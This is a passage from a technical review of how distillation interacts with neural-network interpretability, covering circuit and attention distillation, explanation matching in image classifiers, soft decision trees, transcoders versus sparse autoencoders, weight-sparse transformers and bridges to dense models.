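Path patching partly confirms the transfer. The correlation of 0.55 means that student heads tended to be important when their teacher counterparts were. With 34 pairs, its 95% interval is roughly 0.25 to 0.75, so some of the difference from the 0.27 for training on answers alone could be noise. The count of circuit heads isn't evidence of transfer, because all 20 of the most important heads were in the circuit before training.

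Wadhwa and colleagues also ran only the first stage of path patching, which finds the value fetchers. Later stages would trace the heads that determine where the value fetchers attend. The student might have learned to fetch objects as the teacher does while still finding the right box by a different mechanism. Its circuit already reached 0.65 before training, so the method seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism and made its last step more like the teacher's, rather than transferred a whole mechanism.

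### Decisions carried by a few heads

*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) also starts by finding the teacher's important heads, but it matches attention instead of activations. The teacher, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, reads a hospital discharge summary and chooses diagnosis codes from a list of 5,651. It writes each code one character at a time, so every choice happens at a single token. Ablating the eight most important of its 1,600 heads removes 62% of its preference for the first letter it writes. The student learns from the teacher's written reasoning and also learns to attend to the same parts of the text as the teacher at the tokens where the teacher makes a choice.

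Saha Roy then measured how much the student's 40 most important heads determine its choice by copying their outputs into a run on another patient's summary, where the model would normally choose something else. For choices between similar codes, this restored 42% of the original preference in an untrained SmolLM3-3B, 48–53% after ordinary distillation on the teacher's reasoning, and 77% with the attention loss. When these heads determine more of a decision, researchers can explain more of it by studying them, so this is unusually direct evidence that a training method can make a student easier to analyse.

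This student is very bad at the task. It scored 0.046 on a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with 0.227 for the teacher, and produced a usable answer for only 29% of summaries. Ordinary distillation scored about the same (0.055) at the same low numerical precision, but 0.130 at higher numerical precision. In Qwen3-4B, a better student, the 40 heads already restored 84% after ordinary distillation, and the attention loss raised this only to 87%. The method also didn't improve every kind of choice.

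Saha Roy doesn't claim that the student copies the teacher's algorithm, and one control suggests that the student doesn't copy it head by head. Applying the loss to the 40 SmolLM3-3B heads that most opposed the right choice worked at least as well as applying it to the most helpful ones. After training, almost none of those 40 heads were among those responsible for the decision. The choice of teacher heads did matter, since the gain disappeared when the attention targets came from unselected heads. The selected teacher heads seem to have determined where the student attended, but not which of its heads did so.

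### Matching explanations in image classifiers

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use a similar idea for images. They add a term to the distillation loss that rewards the student for producing the same heatmap as the teacher for the class the teacher chose:

$$L = L_{\text{distillation}} + \lambda\,\bigl(1-\cos(E_t, E_s)\bigr),$$

where $E_t$ and $E_s$ are the two heatmaps. They use Grad-CAM for ordinary networks. For B-cos networks, which have an architecture designed to make their decisions easier to explain, they use the explanations that the network itself provides.

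The method helps most when data are scarce. With 50 ImageNet images per class, it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 49.8% to 54.9% and its agreement with the teacher from 55.5% to 61.7%. With the full dataset, accuracy didn't change and agreement rose by only 0.4 points.

The heatmaps improved more clearly. One test used photographs of everyday objects and a teacher trained to keep its explanations on the object. About 76% of the heat in the teacher's explanations fell inside the box that people had drawn around the object. The figure was 60% for an ordinary student and 71% for a student trained to match the teacher's explanations. The second student also classified the objects better. A vision transformer trained this way copied how a convolutional teacher's explanations changed when the image shifted by a few pixels.

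They also tested whether students learn to use the right cue. In the training data, water birds always appeared on water and land birds on land, but the teacher had learned to focus on the bird. On test images with the backgrounds swapped, training a MobileNet student to match the teacher's explanations raised its accuracy from 22.3% to 36.0%. Guessing between the two classes would give 50%, so the student still relied mostly on the background. The teacher also made mistakes on these images. Another student was right on 20.5% of them and disagreed with the teacher on 44.5%, so the teacher was right on at most 65%.

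Even when the heatmaps match, the student and teacher may still use different circuits.

### Checking an explanation or finding one

Wadhwa and colleagues list three conditions for circuit distillation: access to the teacher's internals, a known circuit for the task, and a student that can already do the task to some extent. Because researchers must locate the mechanism in the teacher before they can use the method, it can't replace the work that the original proposal was meant to save.

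Training a student to copy a teacher's mechanisms can help test an explanation of the teacher. If researchers have identified the right teacher heads, copying those heads should help a student more than copying others. The results with matched heads, whole layers and random heads fit this prediction, as does Saha Roy's control with unselected teacher heads. But this test can't show that an explanation is complete, because a student may benefit from copying only part of a mechanism. Copying also makes an explanation reusable, because someone who knows what a value fetcher does in the teacher has a good idea of what to look for in the matched student heads, though they would still need to check.

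A student can also suggest where to look in the teacher, even if nobody trained it to copy a mechanism, but only an experiment on the teacher can confirm the result. Someone who found the next-number head that Haskins and Adams describe in DistilGPT2 could look for a similar head in GPT-2, find one, and ablate it. But they would learn almost nothing from DistilGPT2 about how GPT-2 handles names, because DistilGPT2 fails that task, as *What Survives Distillation?* shows.

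Discovery would be easier if the student responded to interventions as its teacher does, including interventions nobody had planned. *MCD* (2026) applies this idea to models that handle images and text, rewarding the student when removing a piece of evidence changes its prediction as it changes the teacher's. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Distillation for Language Models*, intervene inside the networks. They replace some of a model's activations with those from a different input and train the student to respond to the swap as the teacher does. They aim for a student that is a faithful but causally simpler version of its teacher, which the original proposal needs. They report lower perplexity and better scores on language tests than with standard distillation. To test whether such a student helps interpretability, researchers could trace a new circuit in it, count how many of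 the resulting predictions hold in the teacher, and compare the result with that from an ordinary student.

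## Distilling into networks built to be readable

A student that copies its teacher's mechanisms can still be as hard to read as any other network. Researchers can instead give the student a readable architecture and use the teacher only as a training signal. Most of the readability then seems to come from the architecture. The teacher makes the student more accurate or makes it imitate a model that people want to understand, but hardly anyone has tested whether it also makes the student easier to read.

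### Soft decision trees

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used trees as students. An ordinary decision tree puts an input through a series of yes-or-no tests and gives the answer stored at the end of the path. In the soft version, each branching point $i$ has a learned filter $\mathbf{w}_i$ and a bias $b_i$, and sends an input $\mathbf{x}$ to the right with probability

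$$p_i(\mathbf{x})=\sigma(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}+b_i),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Each endpoint stores fixed class probabilities, and the tree outputs those of the endpoint that the input is most likely to reach. Because the branching probabilities change smoothly, gradient descent can train the whole tree at once, on labels or on soft targets.

For handwritten digits, a person can view each filter as an image. One branching point only had to separate 3s from 8s, and its filter responded to the two areas where extra ink would turn a 3 into an 8. A tree of depth 8 has 255 filters, but a person needs only the eight along a prediction's path to explain it.

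Frosst and Hinton trained trees of the same depth with and without a teacher:

| Data | Tree, labels only | Tree, with teacher | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect Four positions | 78.63% | 80.60% | – |
| Measurements of printed letters | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

Distillation closed about half of the accuracy gap between the tree and the neural network on digits, and about a sixth of it on letters. The distilled tree for digits still made four times as many errors as the neural network.

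This is a proper from-scratch control, but only for accuracy. Both digit trees need eight filters per explanation, and Frosst and Hinton don't compare how clear the filters are. A teacher could still shorten explanations by letting a shallower tree reach the same accuracy. For example, if a distilled tree of depth 6 were as accurate as an undistilled one of depth 8, each explanation would need two fewer filters. Frosst and Hinton report accuracy at only one depth for each dataset, so we can't tell from their results whether this happens.

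The tree also doesn't explain the neural network. Frosst and Hinton write that the tree works in a completely different way, and they meant it to replace the network.

*Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) suggests that access to a teacher's internals could help more than access to its outputs. Learning a decision tree from data is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, and it remains hard even with access to a network's output on any input. The paper gives an algorithm that efficiently extracts the tree from a network, provided the network's activations already linearly encode the steps along the tree's paths. Such a teacher would help researchers find a readable model that they might never find from data alone.

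### Copying a layer's function

A small tree can't do the work of a language model, but a transcoder can stand in for one MLP layer at a time. It usually has many more neurons than the layer and keeps most of them inactive. For an input $\mathbf{x}$, a common form of its loss is

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x})-\hat{\mathbf{y}}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i,\qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}=\mathbf{b}+\sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i,\qquad f_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}+a_i).$$

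Feature $i$ has an encoder direction $\mathbf{e}_i$, which determines what activates it, and a decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, which it adds to the output. The offsets $a_i$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are learned. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the largest few activations. Training any of these versions is distillation, but the training signal is the layer's output vector instead of the model's probabilities.

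An SAE trained on the layer's output has nearly the same formula, but it computes $f_i$ from $\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x})$ instead of $\mathbf{x}$. This matters when different computations give the same output. Suppose one neuron writes (1, 1), and two others write (1, 0) and (0, 1). The output is (1, 1) when the first neuron is active and also when the other two are. An SAE receives the same vector in both cases and has to describe them the same way, while a transcoder receives the two different inputs and can tell them apart.

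Korznikov and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs on their sparse story-writing model, where the true directions are known. On average, each true direction had a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the closest transcoder direction and 0.46 with the closest SAE direction. The transcoder's reconstruction error was 1.0% of the output's variance, compared with 3.8% for the SAE. This is an easy case for a transcoder because the layer, unlike ordinary layers, has the same form as the transcoder, so the transcoder could in principle copy it exactly.

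A student layer may instead learn to copy its teacher's neurons, as partly happened in an early experiment with sparse distillation. The teacher was the second MLP layer of a two-layer model trained on children's stories, and the student had four times as many neurons. About 29% of the student's neurons had almost the same output direction as one of the teacher's, which is roughly one copy for every original neuron. The rest were active much less often. The researcher rated how clearly each of the first 50 neurons responded to a single concept, on a scale from 0 to 4. The copies averaged 1.2, the other neurons 2.8, and the features of an SAE 3.2.

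But the copies reproduced most of the layer's behavior, so the readable neurons left most of it unexplained. Even with the weakest sparsity penalty, the student's reconstruction error was three times the SAE's, though an SAE has an easier task because it receives the activations it has to reproduce. When another researcher used stronger penalties on a four-layer model, the copies almost disappeared, and nearly all the neurons still in use seemed interpretable. Replacing a layer with one of these students avoided 81–96% of the damage that deleting the layer would have done to the model's predictions.

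### Transcoder features that are existing neurons

Copies also account for much of the activity in recent transcoders. In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 with those of the same neuron. These are some of their results for layers two-thirds of the way through each model:

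| Model | Features in transcoder | Share that match a neuron | Their share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 262,000 | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 262,000 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 262,000 | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 164,000 | 8.0% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,000 | 16.2% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32,000 | 39.4% | 64.9% |

Neuron features make up a minority of each dictionary, but on average they were active over ten times as often as other features. They are much less common in early layers.

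The other features often depend on a transcoder's random starting weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in these weights. Each transcoder had about a million features, but only 22,000 had a close match in the other transcoder, and nearly half of those were neuron features.

They then compared transcoders with a simpler alternative, a sparsified MLP, which keeps the original layer but sets all except its most active neurons to zero. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons can describe a model's computation about as sparsely as SAE features can. Shabalin and Piotrowski used three measures of faithfulness:

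- **Reconstruction:** how much of the variance in the layer's output the replacement leaves unexplained. Transcoders did better.
- **Replacement:** how far the whole model's predictions move when the replacements do the work of its MLP layers, measured by KL divergence. Sparsified MLPs did better once the researchers had trained a linear correction to their outputs.
- **Local response:** whether small changes in the input change the replacement's output as they change the original's. For this, the researchers compared the two Jacobians, which are tables of how much each output number changes with each input number.

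The replacement result is somewhat unfair to transcoders, because the researchers trained the linear correction partly to reduce the KL divergence but used the published transcoders without further training. A transcoder with the same extra training might catch up.

The Jacobians are better evidence that many transcoder features don't describe the layer's computation. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the original layer's Jacobian. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. In late layers, the cosine similarity was 0.1 to 0.2 higher for sparsified MLPs than for full transcoders.

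The researchers tested readability by giving a language model ten text excerpts that activated one feature and ten that activated another, then asking it which feature a new excerpt belonged to. In this test, neurons matched transcoder features only at their strongest activations. Transcoder features were also much better than neurons at detecting common two-word phrases such as "social security". For each of 1,500 phrases, the researchers picked the feature that best detected it and checked the text that activated that feature most. That text contained the phrase 76% of the time for transcoder features and never for neurons.

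A transcoder can be easier to read than the layer it imitates, but partly because it describes the layer's behaviour using features that the layer may not use. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents these extra features.

### Distilling a layer into its own architecture

In an appendix, they removed the sparsity constraint to find out what a student layer learns from its teacher alone. The teacher was an MLP layer from Gemma 3 4B with 10,240 neurons. The students had the same architecture with the same number of neurons or fewer, and learned to match the layer's outputs. The last column assumes that each student neuron can copy only one teacher neuron:

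| Neurons in student | Teacher neurons with a match | Most that could have one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,240 | 72.6% | 100% |
| 5,120 | 28.2% | 50% |
| 2,560 | 6.3% | 25% |
| 1,280 | 0.9% | 12.5% |

The widest student explained all but 2.3% of the output's variance, yet more than a quarter of the teacher's neurons had no counterpart in it. Longer training might have produced more matches, but a student can reproduce a layer's function very closely without having all the same neurons.

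The narrowest student left 15.2% of the variance unexplained, a modest loss for a layer with almost no matching neurons. Students mostly copied the teacher neurons with the largest average squared activation and seem to have approximated some of the others with mixtures of neurons. For example, one teacher neuron responds to an opening bracket before an aside. No neuron in the 2,560-neuron student matches it, but several punctuation neurons together have a similar effect, and one that responds to dashes contributes the most. Someone reading the student's neurons would find a dash detector and might not realize that the teacher has a separate neuron for brackets.

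### Weight-sparse transformers

A transcoder limits how many features are active at once, but each feature can still connect to thousands of others. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* explains that setting most weights to zero limits the connections themselves, which makes circuits easier to trace.

Gao and colleagues trained such models from random weights, without a teacher. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually raised the share of zeros over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero. They also set three-quarters of the activations to zero at many points in the network.

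Besides the 16-fold difference in circuit size from dense models, they found that removing more weights made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both, because the same number of connections was spread over more neurons, leaving each neuron with fewer connections.

One of these circuits also led to a correct prediction about how other models would fail. To decide how many brackets should close a Python list, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough. The average falls as the list gets longer, so the model should treat long nested lists as flat ones. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. Studying a readable network can therefore lead to correct predictions about an ordinary one, even without distillation, though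 this result doesn't show that the dense models use the same circuit.

The main drawback is the extra computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models with the same ability. Graphics processors get their speed from multiplying large, regular blocks of numbers, so they can't skip much work when the zeros are scattered. The researchers also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists both problems.

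Later work mostly supports the claim that weight sparsity helps. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* used a language model to briefly describe when each weight matters, then tested each description on new text. The descriptions passed for 17–35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 5–9% in two dense models.

A LessWrong post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the circuit-size comparison on three language tasks. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two, and results on the third were mixed. The post also provides good evidence that pruning can find circuits the full model doesn't use. In one test, the author pruned for a meaningless task, predicting "is" after male names and "when" after female names. Pruning still found a circuit that was over 95% accurate, with about 30 nodes compared to about 10 for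 predicting "he" or "she".

Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". The two names in the pruning data always had different genders, so a circuit could get the right pronoun by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Many of the pruned circuits did this and failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% in those cases, so it must have been using a different method.

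The author blames the pruning method, not sparse training. The post also replaces removed activations with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues use averages, which gave larger and possibly more faithful circuits. The size comparison needs repeating with a stricter test of faithfulness before anyone relies on the factor of 16.

### Bridges to an existing model

A weight-sparse model trained on its own explains only itself. Gao and colleagues therefore tried to tie one to an existing dense model using bridges, which are small networks that translate between the two models' activations. There is a bridge before every attention and MLP layer. The sparse model and the bridges train together on four goals:

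1. The sparse model should predict the next token in ordinary text.
2. Each bridge should turn the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and back again.
3. If the dense model runs up to some layer and the sparse model takes over from there, the final probabilities should match the dense model's.
4. The same should hold if the sparse model runs first and the dense model takes over.

The last two goals use the KL divergence from the dense model's probabilities, as ordinary distillation does. When the sparse model takes over at the start, the third goal is almost the same as training on soft targets. Later handovers are stricter because the sparse model has to continue the dense model's computation from partway through.

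They tested this twice, each time changing one channel in the sparse model and translating the change to the dense model through a bridge. In the first test, the channel indicated whether a string had opened with a single or a double quotation mark. Changing it to indicate a single mark made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. In the second, the channel indicated whether a line of code should end with a colon. Changing it had the expected effect on the dense model, but a weaker one.

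These results suggest that a bridge can locate information the dense model uses. They are less informative about circuits, because both tests change what the model represents at one point and don't trace how the model computed it. Gao and colleagues chose both channels by hand and call the results preliminary.

### What the teacher adds

Without a teacher, the weight-sparse models and the Sparse Transformer became more readable than comparable dense models, so a sparsity constraint alone is enough to make a model much more readable. A teacher can make a readable model more accurate, as it did with soft decision trees, but no published experiment seems to compare the readability of the same sparse architecture trained with and without a teacher.

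If a teacher's soft targets lower a sparse model's loss, developers could remove more of its weights until the loss rises back to where it was, which might make its circuits smaller. But Gao and colleagues found that training sparse models on more text improved their predictions and generally made their pruned circuits larger, so soft targets could make circuits either smaller or larger. Researchers could test this by training pairs of sparse models from the same random weights, using soft targets for only one in each pair, and comparing circuit sizes at equal loss.

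The stronger reason to use a teacher is to make the student's explanation apply to another model. Separately trained sparse and dense models may work differently. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained both kinds to predict steps in simple logical proofs. The circuits of a dense model and one with 75% of its weights at zero shared few connections, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance. The circuits seemed to share many attention heads, but most of this overlap disappeared when the researchers broke ties between equally scored heads at random.

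Starting from the dense model's weights may not preserve its circuits either. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes an existing model's attention sparse. In GPT-2, the important heads before and after this training overlapped only partly, and the attention patterns matched only somewhat better than chance. This training was meant to simplify the model's computation, not preserve it. Bridges are meant to produce a closer match, but showing that they do would require comparing a bridged sparse model's circuits with the dense model's, using an unbridged sparse model as the control.

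### What the student fails to reproduce

Any difference between the student and the teacher remains unexplained. For a transcoder, the layer's true output is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x})=\hat{\mathbf{y}}+\mathbf{r},$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ is the part that the transcoder misses. Researchers can leave $\mathbf{r}$ out, but then the model may give a different answer from the one they wanted to explain. If they add it back, the answer is right, but some of it comes from a vector with no labelled parts. The problem grows when they replace many layers, because errors in early layers also change the inputs to later ones.

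A stronger sparsity constraint usually makes the student easier to read but also makes $\mathbf{r}$ larger. The average size of $\mathbf{r}$ can also be misleading. Suppose a behaviour occurs on one token in a thousand, and the layer's output varies as much on those tokens as on others. A transcoder that captures nothing on those tokens adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the unexplained variance, so explaining that behaviour requires measuring the error on those tokens directly.

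However, some of the error may not matter. Shabalin and Piotrowski's corrected neurons explained less variance than transcoders did, but they preserved the model's predictions better.

A student can match its teacher's outputs exactly and still misrepresent how the teacher computes them. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines transcoders whose features can write to several later layers. In a small logical model with a known circuit, such a transcoder can replace a chain of steps with several one-step shortcuts that produce the same outputs. If the real model first computes whether A and B are both true and then uses the result to compute C, the transcoder may compute C directly from A and B. Its outputs would be correct, but it would wrongly imply that changing the intermediate result in the real model has no effect on C.
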